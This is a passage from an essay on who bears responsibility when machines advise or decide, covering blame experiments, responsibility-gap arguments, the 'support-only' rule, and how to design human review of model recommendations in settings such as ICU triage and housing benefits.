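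In those dilemmas, participants agreed with the machine's answers more than with the human ones, but they agreed less with answers they *believed* came from a machine, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to favouritism towards humans. However, participants judged the source themselves after reading each answer, so they may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they found it cold or wrong. Krügel and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the source at random, and in their experiments the label made much less difference.

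Although the study appeared in August 2026, its machine answers came from models that were already old when the participants read them in 2024. Garcia and colleagues warn that the detection rates and the preference for machine answers both need new tests. They predict that the bias against supposed machine answers will persist. The clues have also changed, and a reviewer can no longer expect a machine's answer to begin by repeating "it is appropriate" from the question.

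Disliking machine advice does little to stop people from being persuaded by it. A doctor may say that she would never take moral advice from software and still be convinced by a paragraph it wrote, particularly if a colleague has pasted the text into an email without saying where it came from.

### How responsible people feel

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel that a result is theirs when a machine restricts what they can do. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each, something went wrong, such as a change in the weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A support system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. The number of actions participants could still select was set at random to six, four, two or one. The system never greyed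 out the right action, but in the last round every action led to a crash, so that everybody experienced at least one.

Participants with a single option felt less responsible than each of the other three groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so feeling responsible seems to depend on having some choice and very little on how much. Participants in all four groups held the developer about equally responsible. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI, although the detailed results include a difference between the groups with one option and six.

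Faas and colleagues attribute the effect to the loss of a meaningful choice. Participants with one option made better decisions in the first nine rounds, so they were less likely to have crashed a drone through their own mistake before answering the questionnaire. This may also have made them feel less responsible.

It is also odd that the other participants felt as responsible as they did right after a crash that no choice could have prevented. A manager could exploit this. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to leave in a pseudo-choice, an option that makes no practical difference. In the experiment, people rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. A benefits official, for example, might have a screen that offers "approve" and "query", in an office that counts every query against her. She might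 feel responsible for decisions that she had almost no power to change, and her managers might encourage that feeling. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they could barely control.

### When the partner is a machine

The drone experiment seems to support the common worry that machines dilute responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something that looks like the opposite. In four studies, people read about a two-member team at a bank that processed loan applications and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. The other member was either a human colleague or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility with a slider, on which 100 meant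 that it all belonged to the person and 0 that it all belonged to the partner. Some imagined themselves as the person, while others judged an employee. The averages were:

| Study and number of people | Person judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious error (602 in both parts) | An employee | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor error | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
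| 3 (296) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (601 in both parts) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants held the person more responsible when the partner was a machine, even when judging themselves. But in the first study, participants with an AI partner still assigned the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as more constrained than a human colleague, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second study. But participants rated autonomy only after they had moved the sliders, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and nobody in the studies had actually lost a job or a loan. The slider also made participants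 divide a fixed total between the two team members, so they could not assign responsibility to the bank that set up the team or the vendor that sold the software, or record that they thought both members were fully responsible.

### Mock jurors and the missed scan

In a study led from Brown University and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. In some versions she had worked without AI, and in others an AI had agreed with her or had found what she missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that jurors saw her as more culpable when the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a radiology AI company, reports that 72.9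 per cent judged against her in that situation. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, thinks this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without any AI. Jurors were less likely to find her liable when the AI had agreed with her than when it had disagreed, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they also learned the AI's error rates. This makes sense, because an AI can catch most bleeds and still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, and the AI flags nine of those and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only nine of its 108 warnings are correct, about 8 per cent. A juror who knows only that the AI was right this time will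 probably think it much more reliable than it is.

The same team then varied what the radiologist did. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a similar case, in which she reached the same wrong conclusion whether she reviewed the scan once or twice. Nearly 75 per cent found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had reviewed it once, compared with 53 per cent when she had reviewed it twice. The study did not examine the jurors' reasons, but a second review seems to suggest that she was careful and used her own judgment.

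### Why the results seem to conflict

In the bank studies, people took on more responsibility themselves when their partner was a machine, which rules out a simple pattern of excusing themselves and blaming others. Who is judging still matters somewhat. In the fourth bank study, people gave an employee a larger share of responsibility than they gave themselves, whoever the partner was.

The machine's role differed more across the three cases. The drone system took options away, so a participant with one button could truthfully say she had little to decide. The bank's AI was a teammate, and nothing in the story prevented the employee from questioning it. The radiologist's AI left the final reading to her and produced a record of what she could have noticed.

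The experiments also made different comparisons. Faas and colleagues compared people who all had a machine but had different amounts of choice. The bank studies compared a machine partner with a human one, who can take much of the blame. The radiology study compared a machine that agreed with one that disagreed, and with no machine. These results could all hold for the same loan officer. She might rate her responsibility for a bad loan at 60 out of 100 when she works with an AI she can overrule, 48 when she works with a colleague, and 30 when the AI leaves her only one button to press. Both "AI reduces responsibility" and "AI increases responsibility" would then be true of her, so either claim needs to specify the comparison.

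### Blame given and blame deserved

How much responsibility a person deserves depends on what she controlled and what she knew or should have known, not on how much she feels or others assign to her. Jurors and study participants respond to these factors, but also to other ones. If the radiologist who looked once was just as attentive as the one who looked twice, the extra blame she received was unfair. A hospital that knew about the experiment could require a pointless second click on every scan, which would make its staff look more careful without making them so.

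Still, the jurors may have been partly right. A radiologist who sees a warning has a reason to look again that her unassisted colleague lacks, and if the warnings are usually correct, ignoring one is a real fault. The AI's agreement is harder to assess. If it independently makes the same mistake, that is some evidence that the scan was difficult. But if she saw the AI's result first and let it guide her reading, its agreement shows only that she followed it and should not reduce her blame.

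Feelings of guilt or innocence are no better as a guide to responsibility. The overseer with one button may feel innocent even though she took the job knowing she could never intervene, and the benefits official may feel guilty about a decision her managers made for her. Even an honest person will misjudge her part in a decision if she doesn't notice that advice changed her verdict.

Blame matters even when it is undeserved, because people try to avoid it. Suppose the triage committee had overruled the model and given the bed to Mrs Adler, and Mr Brandt had died. His family's lawyer could have shown a jury the model's printed recommendation to save him. A clinician who expects this has a reason unrelated to either patient to agree with the model.

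## Should machines only support human decisions?

A common proposal is that machines should only support serious decisions and a person should make them, so that somebody always answers for the result. Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the fear of a responsibility gap, so it matters whether such gaps exist and whether a human decision-maker would close them.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that an ordinary machine's manual lets the operator take over control and responsibility from the manufacturer, because it sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error where to wait for passengers. One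 of them leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A statistic about how well most lifts perform would not help, since it doesn't predict any particular failure.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers something worse. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, the officer who sent it did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Together, the two papers give this argument:

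1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it.
2. Some machines act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict or control.
3. So it can be unfair to hold the makers or users responsible for harm that these machines do.
4. The machines cannot be responsible themselves.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of this harm.

Sparrow adds a premise about war and draws a further conclusion:

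6. A just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.
7. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

He defends the sixth premise by arguing that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Matthias does not call for a ban. He thinks society will not give up learning machines, so its moral practice and laws will have to change.

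The second premise fits the lifts better than it fits the model in the intensive-care case. A lift that learns on the job can behave differently tomorrow than it did in today's test. A language model usually stays the same between updates, so a hospital can find out quite a lot in advance about how the model handles old notes. Nobody could have predicted the exact paragraph about Mrs Adler, but the committee didn't need to predict it, only to open the note.

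The step to the third line is also doubtful. Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because her orders no longer determine what it does. But an officer who deploys such a weapon also knows that it might choose badly, and it is hard to see why that risk should excuse her when the risk of a stray shell does not. She may well deserve less blame than if she had ordered the bombing herself, but the argument works only if she deserves none.

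### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think the idea of a responsibility gap is confused. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Daniel Tigard's argument for this view. If responsibility for a harm traces back to a person, there is no gap. If it traces back to nobody, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then no responsible party is missing, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be held responsible.

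One of Matthias's examples seems to support Tigard. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. It isn't obvious why a learning vehicle that steered itself into the same hole should raise a new problem. The best answer is that some machines take over work that a person used to answer for. If a doctor had given the bed to Mr Brandt without any machine, Mrs Adler's daughter would have had someone to question and perhaps to blame. If the hospital installs a system that leaves her with nobody, she has lost that through the hospital's choice and can reasonably complain.

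*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the gap argument incoherently treats the weapon as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the decisions are the programmers' own, the programmers should answer for them. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a fairly good reply. A commander doesn't fully control a ten-year-old with a rifle, and the child makes real choices, but it would be wrong to treat the child as a responsible adult. So it is at least possible to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. It is much less clear whether any existing machine does so, and Sparrow himself says the weapons of his day raised no new problem of this kind.

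Others accept that the gap exists and try to fill it. Sven Nyholm, whose work Danaher also summarises, compares people who use autonomous machines to supervisors, who can be responsible for what their staff do without controlling every action. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give the relatives someone to hold accountable, who could resign or face a penalty. But accepting blame in advance does not make a person blameworthy, just as a father can pay for a broken window without having broken it. That person also could not tell the relatives why the machine bombed those soldiers, which they wanted to know.

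A European Commission report on self-driving vehicles, by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, lists five things that can be missing when a machine decides. Three concern past harm: someone to explain it publicly, someone to blame, and someone to pay. The other two concern the future: a duty to prevent harm and a willingness to take responsibility. An insurance fund can pay the victims even if no person made the decision. Having a human decide is a more plausible way to provide someone who can explain the harm and, sometimes, someone to blame.

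### Where the rule comes from

The best-known statement of the support-only rule is a typed page stating that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". People usually describe it as a page from a 1979 IBM training manual. The page may well be genuine, but the evidence for that description is thin, and the date depends on one person's word. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author said it came from internal IBM training. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for the original several times without success, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. IBM's website now prints the line above *AI decision-making* (Bonderud,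 2025) and credits it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", without giving a source.

The slogan's argument is also incomplete, because its conclusion follows only if whoever makes a management decision must be the one accountable for it. Organisations often separate these roles. A branch manager may have to answer for a loan that her deputy approved while she was on holiday, so she could presumably also answer for one that a computer approved.

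Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different reason for limiting what computers decide. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, such as passing judgment in court or treating psychiatric patients. He thought a computer might reach the right verdict, but on a basis that no human being should accept, because it has never lived a human life. This argument would apply even if a named official answered for every verdict. It also casts doubt on some forms of support, since a judge who adopts a computer's recommended sentence may be passing on a judgment made on the basis Weizenbaum rejected.

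In 1992, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that computers have no intentions and so cannot be moral agents, but that a badly designed system can hide this from its users. An interface that talks like a person makes the computer seem to be the one acting, while a system that leaves people only mechanical tasks makes them feel that they are not acting at all. Friedman and Kahn wanted designers to avoid both, so that users would keep seeing the decisions as their own.

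Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, is more permissive. He thinks it can be reasonable to defer to an expert, whether a person or a computer, if people keep what he calls background oversight, which means checking from time to time that the expert still does what they authorised and being ready to withdraw the authority. He also thinks that some things, such as choosing a present for a friend or doing a crossword, lose their point if anyone else does them for us, even if a computer might do them better. This is a good reason not to let a machine decide whether to forgive a brother. It has less force in a hospital, where the patients care mainly about who gets the bed and why, and where one doctor often decides on behalf of another.

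Alrawashdeh also allows machines to make some decisions. In her view, only moral agents should make original decisions, which set the rules, because only moral agents can answer for such decisions. A computer may make derivative decisions, which apply the rules, if each traces back to a person who is willing to take responsibility for it. Under this principle, a program could assign the intensive-care bed by itself if the hospital had decided to give the bed to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise the most. Asking a language model "Who should have the bed?" would violate the principle unless the committee set the priorities itself, because the model would otherwise be choosing the standard as well as applying it.

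Alrawashdeh admits that the line between the two kinds is blurry, and machine learning makes it blurrier. Suppose a hospital trains a program on ten years of its doctors' triage decisions, and the program gives age a lot of weight. The program seems to be applying a standard, but nobody decided how much age should count. The hospital could fix this by finding out how much weight age has and then approving or changing it. Somebody would then have made the original decision.

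### What each kind of support leaves to the person

"Support" can mean supplying facts, raising questions, or recommending a verdict. Writers have proposed all three for artificial moral assistants, programs that would help people make better moral decisions.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, defend the most modest kind. They reply to engineers who think robots will inevitably need moral reasoning because they will work in hospitals and on battlefields. Being in a morally charged situation, they argue, is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it doesn't bite anyone, but it doesn't need ethics. Their main example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. The operator decides what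 to do.

An assistant of this kind could also report on the person who uses it. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen suggested in 2015 that software might monitor someone's sleep and stress and warn her when she was likely to judge badly. A triage committee could learn that one of its members had been awake for 22 hours. If the assistant supplies only facts, the committee still has to work out what matters, weigh it and choose. But whoever decides which facts to include has already made some of these choices. If a summary includes every patient's diagnoses but leaves out their wishes, the committee will probably decide based on diagnoses.

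Programs that raise questions have existed since at least the 1980s, when Perry Miller built ATTENDING, which asked an anaesthetist for her plan and then criticised it. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a moral version, a "Socratic" assistant that asks the user to define her terms, points out factual mistakes and contradictions, and never offers a verdict. In the intensive-care case, such an assistant might have pointed out that the note about Mrs Adler's wheelchair was four years old and asked whether she still used one. It might also have asked what each patient's chances would be without the bed.

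An assistant that asks questions but gives no verdict helps the committee notice some of what is relevant, and leaves the committee to weigh it and decide. Krügel and colleagues found that a bare recommendation swayed people about as much as one with an argument, and an assistant that gives no verdict avoids that influence. It can still steer people, for instance by asking four questions about Mrs Adler's frailty and none about Mr Brandt's.

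The third kind is the artificial moral advisor that Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu described in 2018. The user first tells it her moral principles, and it then collects the facts and recommends what those principles imply. In Alrawashdeh's terms, the user makes the original decision and the program works out the derivative one. But few people can state their principles precisely enough. A doctor may be sure that age and need both matter but not know how many years of life would outweigh how much need, and three doctors on a committee would probably give three answers. An ordinary language model usually makes a recommendation without prompting users for their principles. It recommends Mr Brandt based on priorities it acquired in training, and the committee can only agree or refuse.

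A committee can do this last job well if its members check the reasons against the file, but the third kind of support doesn't make them do so. The Socratic assistant at least requires them to have a view before it can question them. So a hospital that wants a person to answer for its decisions has good reason to prefer facts and questions to recommendations, unless the recommendations are so much more accurate that patients would suffer without them.

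### Slower and sometimes worse

A person who makes the final decision can overrule a machine that was right. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* quotes Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, who thinks people have a horrible record of deciding who should live or die. She suggests that if machines would decide better, the real question is whether we can ethically refuse to let them.

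The post answers that machines can fail in more extreme ways than people. Two simple pricing programs, for instance, once reacted to each other's prices until a book about flies cost $23 million. A person with odd moral views is odd only within limits, which her friends can learn. A machine might do better than people 99.99 per cent of the time and still do something terrible the rest of the time.

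Whether this is a good reason to keep a person in charge depends on how bad the failures can get. If a person makes a mistake in one decision out of 100 and a machine in one out of 10,000, the machine does less harm overall unless its mistakes are on average more than 100 times as bad. With an autonomous weapon, they could be. When two patients need the same hospital bed, a machine can hardly do worse than give it to the wrong one, and a tired doctor can make the same mistake. The reply is much stronger for weapons and markets than for individual triage decisions, although one fault in a model that many hospitals use could still harm many patients.

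A Danish trial in Corti's field, published by Stig Blomberg and colleagues in 2021, provides some evidence of how much is lost when a person makes the final decision. Software alerted emergency dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests, but the dispatchers who received alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not. The software alone would have caught more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms. The trial shows that good information can fail to improve a person's decision. It doesn't show that the software should have decided, because sending an ambulance on every alert might have saved some callers and delayed help for others.

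Sometimes no human is available to make the decision. Matthias describes a program that checks tissue samples for lung cancer in remote areas without a senior pathologist. Requiring one to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. In other settings humans are too slow, and Sparrow expects air combat to become so fast that pilots cannot react in time. He adds that any army that kept people in charge would then be at a disadvantage, so armies would be under pressure to let machines decide even when the stakes are very high.

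The support-only rule looks too strict for the cancer program because it would leave some patients without a diagnosis. Alrawashdeh's rule works better. Somebody decided that the program should risk frightening a healthy patient rather than miss a cancer, and that person can answer for the choice even if no doctor sees the slide. For weapons, the lack of time is itself an argument against using them, as Sparrow argues.

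In 2008 Blay Whitby proposed replacing the large questions about machine morality with the more practical question of when people would accept a moral judgement from a machine. He concluded that they sometimes would, and noted that computers already made such decisions, though he did not think this was a good thing. People accept these decisions partly because computers seem free of prejudice, which Whitby considered a myth because computers can carry their designers' prejudices. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish acceptance from acceptability, with the example of people who accept phones that track them. A benefits claimant may accept a program's decision because she thinks the program is neutral, or because appealing would take eight months. Neither is a strong reason for the benefits office to stop answering for the decision.

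### When support becomes the decision

Friedman and Kahn foresaw the main practical problem with the rule, using the example of APACHE, a program that estimated the risk of death for patients in intensive care and could help doctors decide when to withdraw life support. Its designers intended doctors to consult it. But if the program gained a good reputation and consulting it became routine, doctors would find it increasingly hard to voice disagreement, and the staff might come to act on its output almost automatically. This could happen even if the hospital had never given the program any authority and a doctor still signed every decision.

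Automation bias makes this drift more likely, and so may people's relief at not having to make a hard decision themselves. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that an interface can create a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves psychologically from their actions, and that the effect is worse when they see the interface as a legitimate authority. A doctor who would hesitate to tell a family that treatment should stop may find it easier to confirm a recommendation on a screen.

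Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go too far when they write that the human being using Corti "holds all of the responsibility for decision making". If the program gives no alert during a real heart attack, and the operator has learned from hundreds of calls that its silence is reliable, she may have done nothing wrong. Some of the responsibility would then belong to whoever told her to rely on it. Sparrow describes a similar case, in which a fighter pilot fires at an icon that software has wrongly marked as an enemy. The pilot made the final decision, but he could not have known better, so requiring him to make it did not ensure that someone could fairly be held responsible.

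However, not every kind of dependence takes away responsibility. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven described users who cannot check an expert system as "epistemically enslaved". Rooksby (2009) replies that this condition is very common and does not automatically destroy a person's moral autonomy. A nurse who reads a thermometer usually cannot check it either, but she is still responsible for how she responds to a reading of 40 degrees, because the thermometer gives only the temperature and she must decide what to do. She has much less left to decide when a model recommends one patient over another.

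In 2022, Ben Green made the broadest criticism of the rule. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they generally rely on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people are bad at this. He argues that such policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can answer any complaint by saying that an official always makes the final decision. He also argues that they shift the blame from the agency and its vendor to that official. Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then letting the public review the plan and reject it if they choose.

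A defender of the support-only rule could accept most of this. Green shows that a person's presence does not guarantee a sound decision, but it doesn't follow that the decision would be better without her. If an agency removed the official, the algorithm would be no less flawed, and the claimant would have one fewer person to appeal to. Green's criticism does mean that an agency should not treat the human decision as a safeguard without evidence that it is one. It also means that an agency should sometimes decide not to use an algorithm at all, an option it may overlook if it focuses on who has the last word.

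### Choices that leave somebody wronged

Danaher accepts that gaps exist and thinks we should welcome some of them. Following Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, he argues that many choices are tragic, meaning that two obligations conflict and a person can meet one only by failing the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may make no mistake and still feel for years that she owed something to the one who died.

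According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices, which have no right answer, in three ways. They tell themselves that the choice isn't really tragic, get somebody else to make it, or make it themselves and live with the result. Making it themselves sounds the most noble, but it exposes them to guilt and to harsh blame from others. Passing it on moves the burden to another person, such as the moderators who look at violent pictures so that other social media users don't have to. A machine can take on the choice without distress, but this relieves people only if we don't then trace responsibility back to whoever delegated the choice.

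Several objections come to mind, and Danaher answers four of them:

- Drawing lots would be just as painless. He agrees for evenly balanced cases, but thinks that dividing money among hospitals, for example, requires somebody or something to weigh the options.
- People who delegate a choice remain responsible for the outcome, as Ezio Di Nucci argues. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice itself could not be, as when two farmers take a dispute about a field to an arbitrator.
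- Companies could use machines to evade blame that they deserve. He accepts the danger and wants open discussion beforehand of whether the choice is really tragic, with public insurance funds for unexpected harm.
- Programming a machine forces people to state their trade-offs, which makes the tragedy harder to ignore. He replies that designers can also build systems that do not reveal how they weigh things, and that this is sometimes preferable.

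The last reply is the hardest to accept. A system that hides how it weighed the options would spare the committee some guilt, but it would also leave Mrs Adler's daughter without the reasons for the decision. In her mother's case, one of those reasons was a mistake about an ankle. If the system had hidden its reasons, nobody would have found the mistake. The case would have looked like a tragic choice between two patients who both needed a bed, and everyone could have sincerely described the death as its sad result.

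Still, Danaher is right that people often blame doctors unfairly for choices of this kind. A hospital can protect its staff from this blame by adopting a public rule for close cases, including a lottery if patients' chances are nearly equal, and promising not to discipline anyone who followed it carefully. A doctor would still explain to the daughter what happened, but would not have to accept blame for the shortage of beds. Danaher limits his argument to reliable systems and tragic choices, and he concedes that constant delegation could weaken people's moral abilities, a worry about deskilling that van Wynsberghe and Robbins also raise.

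### Where the rule makes sense

The support-only rule needs more than the claim that machines cannot be responsible. Someone who wants to apply it to a particular kind of decision has to believe four things:

1. The people affected are owed reasons for the decision in their own case, beyond an explanation of the general policy.
2. The person who decides can learn enough in the available time to have her own reasons, and has the power to act on them.
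3. Having her decide does not make the outcomes so much worse that the people affected would reasonably prefer to do without her.
4. Nobody else, such as the official who approved the system's rules, could give those reasons just as well.

Better machines may change whether the third claim holds, because it is partly factual, but they will not affect the first, which is a moral claim.

All four are most plausible for decisions that are fairly rare, seriously harm one identifiable person, allow hours or days for thought, and depend on facts a person can check. Examples are sending someone to prison, taking a child from its parents, withdrawing life support, and stopping a family's housing payments on suspicion of fraud. A claimant like Mr Costa can reasonably want an official to tell him why she believed he had moved in with his sister, and the official has time to check whether he did.

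The claims are least plausible for lifts, spam filters and car brakes, where nobody wants a personal explanation or has time to give one. The second claim fails for the cancer program in a village without a pathologist, where a patient would probably rather have the diagnosis than wait for someone to answer for it. The fourth claim fails for routine decisions made in large numbers, such as who gets a vaccination reminder, because the person who set the rule can explain it to everyone at once.

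Intensive-care triage falls in between. If the software lists the two or three decisive facts with their dates, a committee with twenty minutes can open the notes behind them, but it can't recheck two thick files. If the committee has only two minutes, the hospital would do better to set its priorities beforehand, let a program apply them, and have the people who chose them explain them to the families.

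## Setting up human review so that someone can answer for the decision

A person can answer for a machine-assisted decision only if she had a fair chance to find the machine's mistakes and form her own reasons. Suppose the housing office has a language model read each claimant's file and recommend whether to stop or continue payments, but allows only an official to stop them. The office still has to settle who is in charge of these decisions, what the official sees and when, and what would make the office switch the model off. It also needs to find out whether the official's review improves the decisions, because review can make them worse.

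### When review adds errors

Suppose the model's recommendation is wrong in 80 of 1,000 files. The officials catch 30 per cent of these errors, so they correct 24 and miss 56. They also wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the 920 correct recommendations, which adds about 28 errors. The office ends up with about 84 errors, four more than if it had followed the model every time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, has names for the four possible outcomes:

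| | Official follows the model | Official overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (920 files) | Correct adherence: 892 | Detrimental override: 28 |
| Model wrong (80 files) | Detrimental adherence: 56 | Corrective override: 24 |

Review breaks even when the officials correct as many errors as they add. If *e* is the model's error rate and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that officials overturn, they have to catch more than this share of the errors:

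*f*(1 − *e*) / *e*

Here that is 0.03 × 0.92 / 0.08 = 0.345, or about 35 per cent. With a better model, officials must catch a larger share of the errors. If the model made only 40 errors in 1,000 files, the same officials would have to catch 72 per cent of them. If it made 20, they would do harm even if they caught every one, because they would add about 29 of their own.

The office can improve the result by sending officials only the files where the model is most likely to be wrong. If 200 of the files contain 60 of the 80 errors, and officials review only those files, then at the same rates they will correct 18 errors and add about four, leaving about 66 in total.

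This arithmetic counts all errors as equally bad. If most of the corrections saved a family from wrongly losing its payments, and most of the new errors let a doubtful claim run for another month, review would be worth having even with 84 errors. Four extra errors might also be acceptable if they came with an official who could explain each decision to the claimant. But officials who miss 70 per cent of the model's errors probably don't know the files well enough to give much of an explanation.

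Experiments suggest that the problem is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as the housing officials do.

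When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did well below the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

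Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. For a sequel on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers by late October 2026. People working with AI did better than people working alone (0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The second figure is fairly uncertain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Still, there is no sign that newer systems have removed the problem.

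Results varied so much between studies that the housing office can't predict its own results from these averages. It could instead compare how well officials alone, the model alone, and officials with the model judge several hundred old files in which the truth later emerged. This would also partly meet Ben Green's demand that agencies show in advance that their oversight works.

### The decision and its owner

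The office should first describe the decision narrowly enough for someone to own it, such as "stopping payments for more than seven days on suspicion of an undeclared move" rather than "reviewing housing claims." It should then name one person who owns the process and can change or suspend it. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says Daria Hvizdalova, who runs AI adoption at a software company, in ITPro's trade-press article *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*

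The owner risks becoming a scapegoat for other people's choices, so she should be senior enough to control what makes review succeed or fail, such as how many files each official gets. Donna Wilczek, another executive in the article, sensibly holds whoever approves the machine's role responsible for that design, and an employee who reviews a case responsible for the decision she is really able to make. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends writing down everyone's role and looking for the underlying cause after a failure instead of somebody to blame.

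### The values already in the system

Next, the owner lists the value choices that somebody has already made. If the model is instructed to recommend stopping payments when a claimant has "probably" moved, someone has to decide how probable is enough. By the threshold formula given earlier, an office that considers a wrongful stop nine times as bad as a wrongful payment should require a probability of 90 per cent. The owner should also list what counts as evidence of a move and what happens to the payments if nobody decides by Friday.

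A public list lets claimants challenge these choices, but it may also show dishonest claimants what to hide. The office can publish the threshold and the default without revealing every clue it looks for. The list will never be complete, because nobody wrote down most of a language model's priorities, but testing the model on paired descriptions of the same case will reveal some of them.

Good rules don't replace the review of individual cases. *Meaningful human involvement*, a set of findings on recruitment software from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, makes this point about managers who help design a scoring model. They do this work long before any candidate applies, so it can't change what happens to a particular person.

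### The machine's role

The owner then chooses one of the model's four roles described earlier, which range from supplying facts to deciding alone. The comparison on old files should guide her. If the officials are better than the model, they will probably also be good at using its recommendations. If the model is better, she may do well to divide the work. For example, the model could put every entry in Mr Costa's file in date order and mark contradictions, and the official could then decide whether they show that he moved in with his sister.

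The evidence for dividing the work is promising but limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. In the follow-up study, some division of labour was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the association. A model that only supplies facts also leaves more work to the officials, and the office loses any accuracy the model's recommendations would have added.

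Staff may come to rely on a model more than the organisation planned. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a program that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to estimate whether a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the program. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. For the housing office, this means planning safeguards for the role the model is likely to end up having.

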